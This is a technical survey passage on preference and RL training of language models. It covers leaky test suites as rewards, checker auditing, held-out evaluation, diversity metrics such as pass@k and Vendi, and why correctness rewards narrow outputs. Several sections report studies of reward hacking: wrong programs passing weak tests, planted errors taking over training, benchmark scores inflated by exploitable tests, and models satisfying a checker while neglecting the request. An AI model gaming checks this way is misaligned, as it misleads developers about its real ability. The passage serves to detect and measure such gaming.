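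In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of such gaps. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version adds about a hundred more to each. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on the same 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in five others. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang then used the extra tests to grade all the models on 292 other problems.

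The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than those trained on the extra tests, but scored 0.20 points lower on the unseen problems, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Training improved both versions by roughly 2 to 3 points on unseen MBPP problems. Judging the first version by its training reward would therefore have overrated it by several points, although training on the original tests barely harmed its ability.

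The second version was trained with the extra tests as its checker, so it may have had a slight advantage in the final comparison. That the difference was small despite this possible advantage makes the result more convincing. The extra tests were also an imperfect standard. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. The rest included correct programs that the tests had rejected, programs that failed on inputs that broke the rules of the problem, and programs that ran out of time. For two other model families, the shares of confirmed errors were 45.4% and 62.8%.

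The share of wrong programs among those rewarded did not rise during training, whereas the errors planted by Egashira and colleagues took over within about 50 steps. Zhang found the same kinds of wrong output in samples from the untrained models. In the largest persistent group of errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on one exploit. Correct and wrong programs that passed earned the same reward, so GRPO gave the wrong ones no advantage. The experiment trained a small model for 400 steps, so it can't rule out that a larger model, or one trained for longer, would learn to exploit the checker's gaps.

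The errors exist before training, so preference pairs would contain them from the start. About 15% of the untrained model's passing programs failed the extra tests. Zhang also calculated this share for each problem, using 16 samples, and it predicted well where wrong programs would later earn rewards (rank correlation 0.80). On the problems this audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. A developer building pairs could run the same audit on the stored samples and drop or repair the flagged problems.

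Weak tests also distort published scores. Zhang cites Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, another collection of software repairs. The audit found that pass rates across 134 public submissions were inflated on tasks with exploitable tests. Because it looked only at existing submissions, it cannot show whether training on similar tests caused the inflation.

### When the trained model hides the checker's quality

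A developer who builds pairs in several rounds will want to test the checker again between rounds. Cieślak and Łubiński found that the natural way to do this can fail badly when success has two requirements. On GSM8K, for example, they required the answer to be both correct and in a box, but one component of their learned checker scored only whether it was in a box.

A common measure of such a component is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random successful output above a random failed one, with ties counting as half. Let $q$ be the share of failed outputs that nevertheless meet the component's own requirement, here the box. Then

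$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

$A_{\text{own}}$ compares successes with outputs that lack the box, the difference the component is meant to detect. $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares successes with outputs that have the box but a wrong answer. A perfect box checker gives successes and these wrong answers the same score, so its $A_{\text{cross}}$ is one half.

Before DPO, the model put 42% of its answers in a box and $q$ was 0.16. $A_{\text{own}}$ was 0.997, $A_{\text{cross}}$ was 0.507, and the AUC was 0.919. After DPO, the model boxed 98% of its answers and $q$ was 0.96. The component still detected missing boxes almost perfectly, with $A_{\text{own}}$ at 0.995, but its AUC fell to 0.506, which is about chance. Nearly all the remaining failures were wrong answers in a correct box, which a box checker cannot detect.

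A developer who saw only the AUC would probably retrain the checker on the new outputs, which can do real damage. In a separate task on electrocardiogram software, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a nearly perfect component on a trained model's outputs, labelled by overall success. The component's AUC on the original model's outputs fell by 0.09 to 0.12 for a small neural network and by 0.43 to 0.48 for a tree-based model. Using the correct labels for the component helped only partly, because the new data contained too few of the relevant failures. Mixing in correctly labelled outputs from before training prevented the loss.

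The same shortage means that a reliable audit can require a lot of labelling. To find 100 answers without a box among random failures, a developer would have to label about 120 failures at $q = 0.16$ and about 2,500 at $q = 0.96$. Keeping failing outputs from the first round and including them in every later audit takes less work. Later audits still need new outputs, because only those can reveal tricks the model has learnt after the first round.

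### Three checkers for three decisions

Building pairs, choosing a checkpoint and reporting a result are separate decisions, and a checker used for one is no longer neutral in the next. A workable division is:

1. Build the pairs with a cheap, strict checker, and add limits on length and content so that an empty answer can't win.
2. Choose the checkpoint with a second checker on prompts that training did not use. Set minimum standards for length and content here too. The winning checkpoint's score will be somewhat too high, because it is the best of several.
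3. Run a third checker once, after fixing every other choice, and have people compare a sample of answers from before and after training.

For instruction following, a developer could build preference pairs with IFEval and IFTrain constraints plus a content check, choose checkpoints using kinds of constraints left out of training, and run the final test on IFBench and by hand. For code, the developer could use a separate test suite, written by a different person, for each of these three steps.

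The training and evaluation checkers need to make different errors. Two answer-matching programs with the same reference answers will both accept a wrong answer wherever the reference is wrong. Model judges can also miss the same errors.

VERI-DPO applies most of this division to preference pairs. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital stays. Their checker compares each claim in a summary with the patient's records and labels it as supported, contradicted or not addressed. A summary with few claims has few chances for error, so a naive rule for picking the preferred summary would favour short, vague ones.

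They sampled eight summaries per prompt. Each summary gained points for supported claims and for having a reasonable number of claims, and lost points for contradictions, repetition and stock phrases. The two summaries in a pair had to differ clearly in score but by no more than six in number of claims. The chosen summary could have at most two apparent contradictions, and the rejected one needed at least one that the checker flagged by a wide margin. This left 1,513 pairs from 2,160 prompts.

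The same checker then picked the checkpoint with the fewest contradicted claims on separate patients, so Liu and colleagues did not fully separate the first two roles. But a checkpoint qualified only if:

- at least 80% of its summaries passed a quality filter,
- their average length was at least 95% of the original model's, and
- they had on average no more than half a claim fewer than before.

The final test added GPT-4o as a second judge and had two researchers compare summaries without knowing which model had written them. On 20 unseen patients, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the training checker and from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o. In 100 assessments, the researchers preferred the new model for accuracy 56 times and the old one 18 times. On 1,000 patients from a later dataset, the share fell from 1.94% to 0.93% according to the training checker,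 but only from 11.17% to 10.22% according to GPT-4o. The checker and GPT-4o saw different evidence, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the improvement was smaller in both datasets when judged by GPT-4o, which had no part in training.

The safeguards (scoring terms for coverage and repetition, and a limit on claim counts) needed an outside test because the training checker alone would have given little reason to keep them. It marked 1.6% of claims as contradicted without the safeguards and 1.3% with them. GPT-4o marked 8.6% without them and 7.4% with them, and the amount of repeated text was five times as high without them.

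The table suggests how to read the scores after training. Quality means a rating of the answer to the request alone, together with the answer's length.

| Training checker | Held-out checker | Quality | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Steady | The model has learnt the checker's particular constraints or errors, or the held-out test is too small to show a gain | Read outputs that pass only the training checker |
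| Up | Up | Steady | A real gain, unless both checkers make the same errors | Have someone read outputs that pass both |
| Up | Up | Down | The model meets the requirements by neglecting the request | Add a content check, compare lengths, try an earlier checkpoint |
| Up | Down | Any | Training rewards wrong outputs or an overly narrow skill | Stop, audit the newly passing outputs, rebuild the pairs |
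| Flat | Up | Steady | The training checker has little left to measure, or a broader skill has improved | Repeat the held-out test on more items |

A developer who looks only at the training checker can easily miss the last pattern. In Pyatkin and colleagues' second round of DPO, the IFEval score fell by 1.4 points while the IFBench score rose by 3.8.

A "flat" result also needs a margin of error. Even with five runs per version and 292 test problems, Zhang could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 1.5 points. A single run on a few hundred prompts will miss considerably larger differences.

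## Measuring whether a model's outputs have narrowed

A held-out checker can confirm that a trained model solves more problems, but not that it still solves them in as many ways. Testing for that is harder, partly because people use "narrowing" and "diversity collapse" for at least four different changes:

1. The model gives fewer wrong answers.
2. It gives fewer distinct correct answers to the same problem.
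3. It solves fewer problems when it gets many attempts at each.
4. Its responses vary less on prompts that have no correct answer, such as a request for a story.

The training is meant to reduce wrong answers, so some loss of variety is harmless. For example, a model that used to miscount the odd numbers in five different ways produces less varied text once it stops making those mistakes. The other three changes may be losses, depending on how people use the model. Losing a correct method matters if a later problem needs it. Solving fewer problems in many attempts matters to someone who samples a hundred programs and keeps one that passes the tests, but it matters little to someone who asks once. Stories have no wrong answers to remove, so only better stories could make up for less variety.

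Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, use two quantities that separate removed errors from lost correct answers:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y \mid x), \qquad q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z$ is the probability that the model gives a correct answer, and $q$ is how that probability is distributed across the correct answers. Based on the eight sampled answers to the odd-number problem, $Z$ is about 3/8, with two thirds of that probability on method A and one third on method B. Training that raised $Z$ to 1 without changing $q$ would only remove errors.

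### Counting successes in many attempts

Pass@k shows whether a model solves fewer problems in many attempts. To estimate it for one problem, a developer samples $n$ outputs, counts the $c$ correct ones, and uses the estimator from Chen and colleagues:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

This is the chance that $k$ outputs drawn from the $n$ stored ones include at least one correct output. With $n=16$, $c=3$ and $k=4$, 715 of the 1,820 possible draws contain no correct output, so the estimate is 0.61. Putting the observed success rate of 3/16 into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 0.56. That shortcut is too low on average because $(1-p)^k$ is curved in $p$, so the errors from over- and underestimating $p$ don't cancel.

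The estimator needs $n$ to be at least $k$, and preferably several times larger. If $n=k$, the estimate for a single problem can only be 0 or 1. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses 256 outputs per problem and reports pass@k at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts, so its pass@256 for each problem only records whether any output passed. The model may still be able to solve a problem on which all 256 outputs failed, because zero successes in 256 attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 1.2%.

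Pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders, as in this example with two problems:

| Success rates on the two problems | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0 | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 30% | 64% | over 99% |

If the second row describes a model before training and the first row describes the same model afterwards, training raised its single-attempt accuracy by half but left it unable to solve one of the two problems. A developer who reports only one value of $k$ will miss either the gain or the loss.

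A very large $k$ also has a drawback, because pass@k then approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving, however small. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. In the example, the model with rates of 0.9 and 0 covers half of the problems at every τ up to 0.9. The other model covers both problems up to 0.1, half of them up to 0.5, and none beyond that. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and a larger $k$ puts more weight on the low values.

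For any single problem, pass@k depends only on $Z$, so it cannot detect the loss of a correct method when another method still solves the problem. That is why pass@8 on the odd-number problem could rise while method B's share fell to one in a hundred.

### Right answers by luck

Many benchmark problems have short numerical answers, which a model can guess. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A set of 128 blind guesses would include the right answer 12% of the time, and a set of 1,024 would include it 64% of the time. If the wording of a problem leaves only 50 plausible values, 128 guesses would succeed 92% of the time. When the number of attempts, $k$, is large, a model that guesses freely can seem to solve a wide range of problems, and training that stops the guessing can seem to narrow that range.

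*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the same estimator, but counts in $c$ only the outputs whose answer and reasoning are both correct. If only one of the three correct answers in the example above had sound reasoning, the estimate would fall from 0.61 to 0.25. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. On two AIME exams, a model trained with RLVR lost its lead over its base model at large $k$ when measured by pass@k, but kept it at every $k$ up to 1,024 when measured by CoT-Pass@K.

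The new measure depends on the judge that checks the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model check each solution several times, and reported results under rules that required at least one approval, a majority, or unanimity. The unanimous rule is important at large $k$, because one mistaken approval can be enough to count a problem as solved. Suppose a model hits the right answer by luck in 20 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge approves 10% of flawed solutions. The chance that it approves at least one of the 20 is 88%. Requiring three independent approvals would lower this to 2%, but a judge that misses an error once will often miss it again, so the real improvement is smaller.

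The judge could also err in the trained model's favour. Wen and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a valid but terse solution from the untrained model might fail. They confirmed some of the judge's verdicts by hand on very difficult problems, which makes this bias less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read solutions to check whether correct answers came from sound reasoning or luck. They took the GSM8K problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts, where luck should matter most. Each model had 25 such problems. The untrained model reached the answer by sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them, and the RLVR model did so on 23. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 out of 6 for the untrained model, leaving out one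 unclear case, and 4 out of 6 for the trained one. Luck alone explains few of the successes they read, but six problems are too few to draw a conclusion about hard competition mathematics. Correct programs are harder to guess than answers to maths problems, so pass@k is more trustworthy for coding tasks if the tests are thorough.

### Comparing outputs with one another

To find out whether a model has lost correct methods, or whether its stories have become more alike, a developer has to compare outputs generated from the same prompt. The measures that need the least compute count word sequences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, counted the distinct sequences of one to five tokens across 16 outputs, then divided by the number expected from random draws of the same length, so that outputs don't score higher just for being longer.

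Such counts rise with new wording even when the content stays the same. Stories by a reasoning model from the Olmo 3 family had a score of 0.80 on this measure, compared with 0.23 for the model before post-training. Yet the stories had become much more alike in meaning, as measured by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The average distance between the embeddings of two stories had fallen from 0.54 to 0.20.

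Embedding distance has the opposite weakness with mathematics, where it can miss a difference in method. Solutions by methods A and B both mention odd numbers and both end in 2500, so their embeddings may be almost identical. Some embedding models also discard everything after the first few hundred tokens, which can remove the step where two long solutions diverge.

An average distance is also hard to interpret as a number of different outputs. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from measures of species diversity in ecology, provides such a number. The developer first puts the similarity of every pair of outputs into an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, in which each output has similarity 1 with itself. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to one, the score is

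$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to $n$, when no two are similar. If the outputs fall into groups, and are identical within each group and unrelated across groups, the non-zero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the outputs. The table compares the score with the average distance for 16 outputs.

| How the 16 outputs are grouped | Average distance | Vendi score |
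|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| 15 and 1 | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Four groups of 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Eight groups of 2 | 0.93 | 8 |

When the number of groups falls from eight to four, the Vendi score halves but the average distance drops by only 0.13. Friedman and Dieng give the average distance's loss of sensitivity as a reason to prefer the Vendi score.

The Vendi score is only as accurate as the similarities used to compute it. If the two groups of eight had an embedding similarity of 0.9 instead of 0, the score would be 1.22, even if one group used method A and the other method B. Karouzos and colleagues point out that when the Vendi score and the average distance use the same embeddings, agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Incoherent outputs can also score high on either measure, so quality needs to be measured as well.

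Programs allow a more direct comparison. Software can parse each program into a tree of its operations and list the small subtrees. The distance between two programs is one minus their overlap, which is the number of subtrees they share divided by the number that occur in either. If they share 30 out of 50 subtrees, the distance is 0.4. The measure ignores comments and layout, but the same algorithm written once with a loop and once with recursion will still seem like two different solutions.

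Counting methods requires deciding which outputs use the same one. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a language model two programs with a short summary of the idea behind each and asks whether the ideas are the same. The same question works for mathematics. However, yes-or-no verdicts on pairs can contradict each other, for example if the judge matches the first solution with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. It is safer to have the judge assign every solution to a named method and have a person check a sample. The two A answers and one B answer in the odd-number example would then have a Vendi score of 1.89.

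Developers often track the entropy of the next-token distribution because training software records it anyway. A drop in entropy is a useful warning sign, but Lochab and colleagues note that a model can remain uncertain about individual tokens while its solutions converge on a few. For example, it may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities but use the same method every time.

For contested questions, the range of views in a model's answers matters more than the wording. Karouzos and colleagues measured this range with a classifier that estimates whether one text contradicts or follows from another. Frequent contradictions among a model's answers can mean that it presents several views or that it is incoherent, and the classifier's score doesn't distinguish between the two.

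### Separating removed errors from lost variety

Wrong answers tend to differ from each other more than correct ones do, so removing them lowers almost any measure of variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore computed the average embedding distance both over all outputs ($D_a$) and over only the correct ones ($D_c$).

Suppose the distance between two correct outputs is always 0.10, while any pair with a wrong output has a distance of 0.40. Before training, 8 of 16 outputs are correct, so 28 of the 120 pairs consist of two correct outputs, and $D_a$ is 0.33. After training, 15 are correct, which makes 105 such pairs, and $D_a$ is 0.14. Overall variety has fallen by more than half, although the correct outputs are as varied as before and $D_c$ is still 0.10. If $D_c$ had fallen too, the model would have lost variety among its correct answers. In the Olmo 3 models, the balance between losing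 wrong outputs and losing variety among correct ones differed widely from task to task.

Reporting $D_c$ and $D_a$ before and after training, together with accuracy, is clearer than dividing the fall in $D_c$ by the fall in $D_a$. That ratio is not the share of real narrowing, because $D_a$ is an average over pairs and training changes how many pairs of each kind there are.

The comparison also needs to use the same prompts for both models. $D_c$ exists only where a model has at least two correct outputs, which usually happens on fewer and easier problems for the untrained model. If a developer averages each model's scores over all its eligible prompts, the "after" figure includes harder problems that the "before" figure leaves out. Counts of methods and Vendi scores are also biased by the number of correct outputs, because 15 are more likely to include a rare method than 3 are. Drawing the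 same number of correct outputs from each model removes this bias.

### A test before and after training

A developer can combine these measures as follows:

1. Choose unseen problems of the kind used in training, and at least one task outside it. For a model trained on mathematics, that could be programming problems or requests for stories.
2. Sample the same number of outputs per prompt from the model before and after training, with identical prompts, temperature and length limits. Use at least 16 outputs for variety, and several times the largest $k$ for pass@k.
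3. Grade the outputs with a held-out checker and plot pass@k for all values of $k$. Where a model rarely succeeds, read the reasoning behind its right answers.
4. Take the problems on which both models have at least four correct outputs, draw four from each model at random, and compare $D_c$ and the number of methods.
5. When comparing two ways of training, also compare checkpoints with equal pass@1.
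6. Repeat the training with three to five random seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices, and report the spread.

Identical sampling settings are the right starting point, but they may not suit both models equally. The untrained Olmo 3 model has a recommended temperature of 1.0, and Karouzos and colleagues ran it at 0.6 to match the others. This lowered its average embedding distance by 11%, which is small compared with the 62% fall after SFT in one line of models, but temperature alone could easily explain a smaller difference between models. It is therefore worth repeating the test at each model's best temperature, chosen on separate problems. If a higher temperature restores the trained model's variety without lowering its accuracy, the loss is easy to reverse.

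The developer also has to decide which text to compare. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning that some models write before their answer, so their figures describe only the answers. In mathematics, the method may appear only in the reasoning, in which case a test for lost methods should include it.

Comparing models of equal accuracy shows whether variety makes a practical difference. Karouzos and colleagues found two Olmo 3 models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the more varied model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7. Some of that advantage may have come from the wrong answers, since a majority vote works better when errors are scattered.

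The training needs to be repeated as well as the sampling, because two training runs on the same data can produce models that use different methods most often. The collapse that Cieślak and Łubiński saw in Phi is convincing partly because it occurred in all three runs.

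## Why training on correctness alone can concentrate outputs

Suppose three training runs on the odd-number problem all produce a model that always answers correctly. The first model always uses method A, the second always uses method B, and the third uses each half the time. A pass-or-fail reward gives all three the maximum average of 1. Lochab and colleagues state as a theorem that every model that gives only correct answers maximises the RLVR objective, however it divides its probability among them. Since the reward is the same for every such mix, the one a run ends with depends on the model's starting point, any penalty for diverging from the reference model, and which answers happen to come up during training.

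### The optimum with a penalty

The objective behind DPO, with its KL penalty of strength $\beta$, does have a single best mix of answers, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, this formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and all probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. In the example, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.25, B 0.125 and wrong answers 0.625.

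| | Method A | Method B | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 25.0% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 41.3% | 20.7% | 38.0% |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 54.4% | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.008% |

The wrong answers all but vanish as $\beta$ falls, while A stays exactly twice as likely as B. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another shows why:

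$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}.$$

When both answers are correct, $r_1 = r_2$, so the last factor is 1. The ideal optimum therefore leaves the old imbalance between them unchanged, and any overall loss of variety comes from removing errors.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that, under common settings, the optimum given by the same formula is itself concentrated, so even a perfect training algorithm would produce a narrow model. One of its two reasons is that small differences in reward become very large differences in probability when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.001$, a bonus of 0.01 multiplies an answer's probability by about 22,000. If a developer gave method B that bonus for being short, B would become about 11,000 times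 as likely as A. A pure pass-or-fail reward avoids this, but many developers add small terms for length or format.

The other reason does apply to a pure correctness check. If the reference model uses one method less often than another, rewarding both equally leaves the ratio between them unchanged, whatever the value of $\beta$. Swapping the two distributions inside the KL divergence, which people often recommend for preserving variety, doesn't change the ratio either. To make A and B equally likely at the optimum, B would need a higher reward than A, by $\beta \log 2$, or 0.069 at $\beta = 0.1$. GX-Chen and colleagues propose small reward increases of this kind for good answers that the reference model rarely gives.

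"Designed to collapse" is too strong a description of a pass-or-fail reward if collapse means losing variety the model had before. The formula shows only that training won't create a balance that was missing. It assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the reference model stays fixed, and that the model can set the probability of each answer separately. At least the first and last assumptions don't hold in real training.

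The formula gives little protection against collapse either. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability. But that probability may be one in a billion, so low that sampling from the model would almost never produce the answer.

### How sampling widens a lead

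During RLVR, the model learns only from the answers it samples. A group of eight contains two A answers and one B answer on average, but if B has a probability of 0.125, 34% of groups contain no B answer.

Lochab and colleagues work out the effect for a simplified model in which every solution method has its own adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a group contains $N_A$ answers by method A and $N_B$ by method B, and every passing answer has the same advantage $A^+$, one GRPO step changes the log ratio of the two methods by

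$$\Delta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \eta\,A^+\,(N_A - N_B),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With two A answers, one B answer and an advantage of 1.29, A's score rises by $2.58\,\eta$ and B's by $1.29\,\eta$. A is then more frequent in the next group, so the lead grows faster. Once B's probability has fallen to 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no example of it, and training has almost no chance to bring it back.

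In a small simulation with three correct outputs, where every probability could be observed exactly, the correct output that started with the highest probability ended up with most of the probability. When all outputs started equal, one of the correct ones still ended up with most of it, but which one depended on chance.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective itself and says that the KL penalty only opposes it. For equally rewarded answers, this is hard to reconcile with the indifference theorem. The proposed remedy is still a useful clue to the cause. It divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. In the eight-answer example, each A answer would then receive 4 and the B answer 8, so each method would total 8. This exactly cancels the advantage A gains from being sampled more often.

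Training on a single fixed set of preference pairs does not create this loop, because the model's later outputs never enter the data. The loop returns when a developer samples new pairs from the trained model.

### Interference between problems

A model doesn't have a separate set of parameters for each problem, so learning to solve one changes its answers to others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write the effect of one small training step on answer $y$ to problem $x$ as

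$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y' \mid x').$$

Here $y'$ is an answer to some other problem $x'$. Reinforcing $y$ makes $y'$ more likely if the two gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposite directions, even if $y'$ is correct. The same formula holds for DPO, using the gradient of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Preference pairs can therefore interfere with other problems too, though this experiment used only RLVR.

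To measure the effect, researchers trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they had each model write four answers per problem, then tracked how the probability of those answers changed. The correct answers became less and less likely as training went on. Average accuracy rose throughout, but after about 300 steps pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, was lower than for the untrained model. Overtraining could also produce that pattern. By the end, GRPO had improved single-attempt accuracy in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark but lowered success over many attempts in ten.

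Across pairs of checkpoints, larger losses of probability on correct answers went with larger drops in pass@128. This correlation is limited evidence that interference from other problems caused the drops, because a stored solution can also lose probability when the model words the same method differently or uses another correct method more often on that problem.

A change of method on Minerva, a benchmark of science and mathematics questions, is stronger evidence. The Qwen models can reason in ordinary language or by writing program code. At first, language was more accurate on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva. During training, the model switched to language on Minerva too, and its performance dropped on the problems it had solved with code. Similarly, in the odd-number example, a model that learns to prefer method A on sums may also try it on the question of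 how many odd numbers add up to 2500, where B is much easier.

Nguyen and colleagues think that easy problems cause this concentration because they supply most of the passing answers. They trained only on problems that the model failed when it always chose the most likely token, and added a penalty for making the original model's answers less likely. Success over many attempts was higher than with ordinary GRPO in all twelve comparisons. Because they changed two things at once, the result doesn't establish that easy problems cause the concentration. Pair building already discards problems that the model always solves, but it keeps many that the model usually solves.

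They also say that the ordinary KL penalty fails because it favours the reference model's most likely answers. This can't be the reason at the exact optimum, because A and B keep their ratio under either form of the penalty. The two forms can still differ in practice because theirs trains on stored answers from the original model, so it can keep reinforcing a method after the current model has stopped sampling it.

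### All-or-nothing labels in DPO

DPO is derived from an objective that penalises the model for moving away from the reference model, but how well DPO keeps the model close to the reference depends on how consistent the labels are. Azar, Rowland and colleagues raised this problem in *A general theoretical paradigm to understand learning from human preferences* (2023).

If judges prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $p$, the DPO loss for that comparison is lowest when

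$$\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best gap is 22, which is very wide but finite, and a larger $\beta$ makes it smaller. A deterministic checker has $p = 1$, so the best gap is infinite for every $\beta$. In the example above, the penalised reward objective with $\beta = 1$ would leave wrong answers with 38% of the probability. DPO on all-or-nothing labels pushes that probability towards zero whether $\beta$ is 1 or 0.1. $\beta$ still affects the path training takes and where the model is when the developer stops, but it no longer sets a finite gap for training to reach.

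This matters for variety as well as for errors. Pairs built from a checker never compare two passing answers, so only the reference model ties A to B. With labels that are right 90% of the time, the lowest loss requires the same gap for A as for B, which forces $\rho(A) = \rho(B)$ and keeps the 2-to-1 ratio. With perfect labels, the loss approaches zero as the wrong answers disappear, even if A ends with 99.9% of the probability and B with 0.1%. DPO then has the same indifference as a reward without a penalty. (People's judgements can have this problem too, if each pair is judged only once.)

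### Three methods, three predictions

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, predict that different training methods reduce variety in different ways. They consider a single prompt with a finite set of possible responses, each with its own adjustable probability. Training moves these probabilities in very small steps. Without an added bonus for variety, the probability of response $i$ changes at the rate

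$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(\phi_i - \bar\phi),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the response's score under the training method and $\bar\phi$ is the average score. The ratio of two correct responses $a$ and $b$ therefore depends only on the difference between their scores:

- For fine-tuning on passing outputs, as in STaR, the difference is $(p_a - p_b)/\rho_c$, where $\rho_c$ is the total probability of correct responses. The more likely one pulls ahead until it has taken everything.
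- For GRPO the difference is zero. The ratio stays put on average, but random sampling moves it about until one response or a small group remains.
- For DPO the score is a decreasing function of the response's own log probability. The less likely of two chosen responses gains on the other until they are equal.

The methods differ largely because their scores are defined differently. The fine-tuning score rises with a correct response's probability, the GRPO score is the same for all correct responses, and the DPO score falls as a response becomes more likely. However, fine-tuning to convergence on a fixed set of passing outputs reproduces the proportions in that set. If two thirds of the outputs use A, the model will use A two thirds of the time. Over many rounds, these proportions drift randomly, since a round with only three passing outputs has a 30% chance of containing no B.

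For GRPO, the prediction of drift conflicts with Lochab and colleagues' prediction that the leading answer pulls ahead on average. Both calculations are correct for the updates they assume. The drift calculation assumes that answers with equal scores grow by the same percentage. Lochab and colleagues assume ordinary gradient steps on a separate score for each answer, with frequent answers getting more steps. A real language model shares its parameters among all answers and fits neither description exactly.

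The DPO prediction doesn't hold under a more realistic account of the pairs. The score Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use compares every response with one constant, whereas DPO compares each response's probability with its probability under the reference model. Those ratios are all 1 at the start of training, so the rarer answer has no advantage. If the individual references are restored in their equation, A and B move towards equal ratios, which returns their probabilities to 2 to 1.

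The number of pairs for each method also matters. Suppose each method has its own score, and the chosen answers are drawn at random from the passing outputs, two thirds of which use method A and one third method B. A DPO step on one pair raises the chosen method's score by $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the current gap between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Early in training, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is about the same for both methods, so A's score rises twice as fast. When A's probability relative to the wrong answers has grown tenfold, B's has grown only about sixfold, and A's lead over B has widened from 2:1 to 3.1:1.

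The weight shrinks as the gap widens, and it shrinks sooner for A, which eventually stops the lead from growing. The two scores rise at the same speed when

$$2\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_A) = \sigma(-\beta\Delta_B).$$

For wide gaps, $\sigma(-z)$ is close to $e^{-z}$, so the difference $\Delta_A - \Delta_B$ settles at $(\log 2)/\beta$. The final ratio of A to B is $2 \times 2^{1/\beta}$, or 4 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and 2,048 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. Actual training would stop long before the ratio reached 2,048 to 1, and shared parameters could raise or lower it. But in this model, DPO concentrates outputs when pairs are drawn in proportion to sampling. Using an equal number of pairs for each method would preserve the original 2-to-1 ratio.

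Even if DPO did make individual correct responses equally likely, it wouldn't make methods equally likely. If method A can be written in 1,000 ways and method B in 100, giving each of these texts the same probability leaves B with 9% of the correct answers, down from a third. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar acknowledge this limitation and note that equalising probabilities doesn't favour responses that differ in substance.

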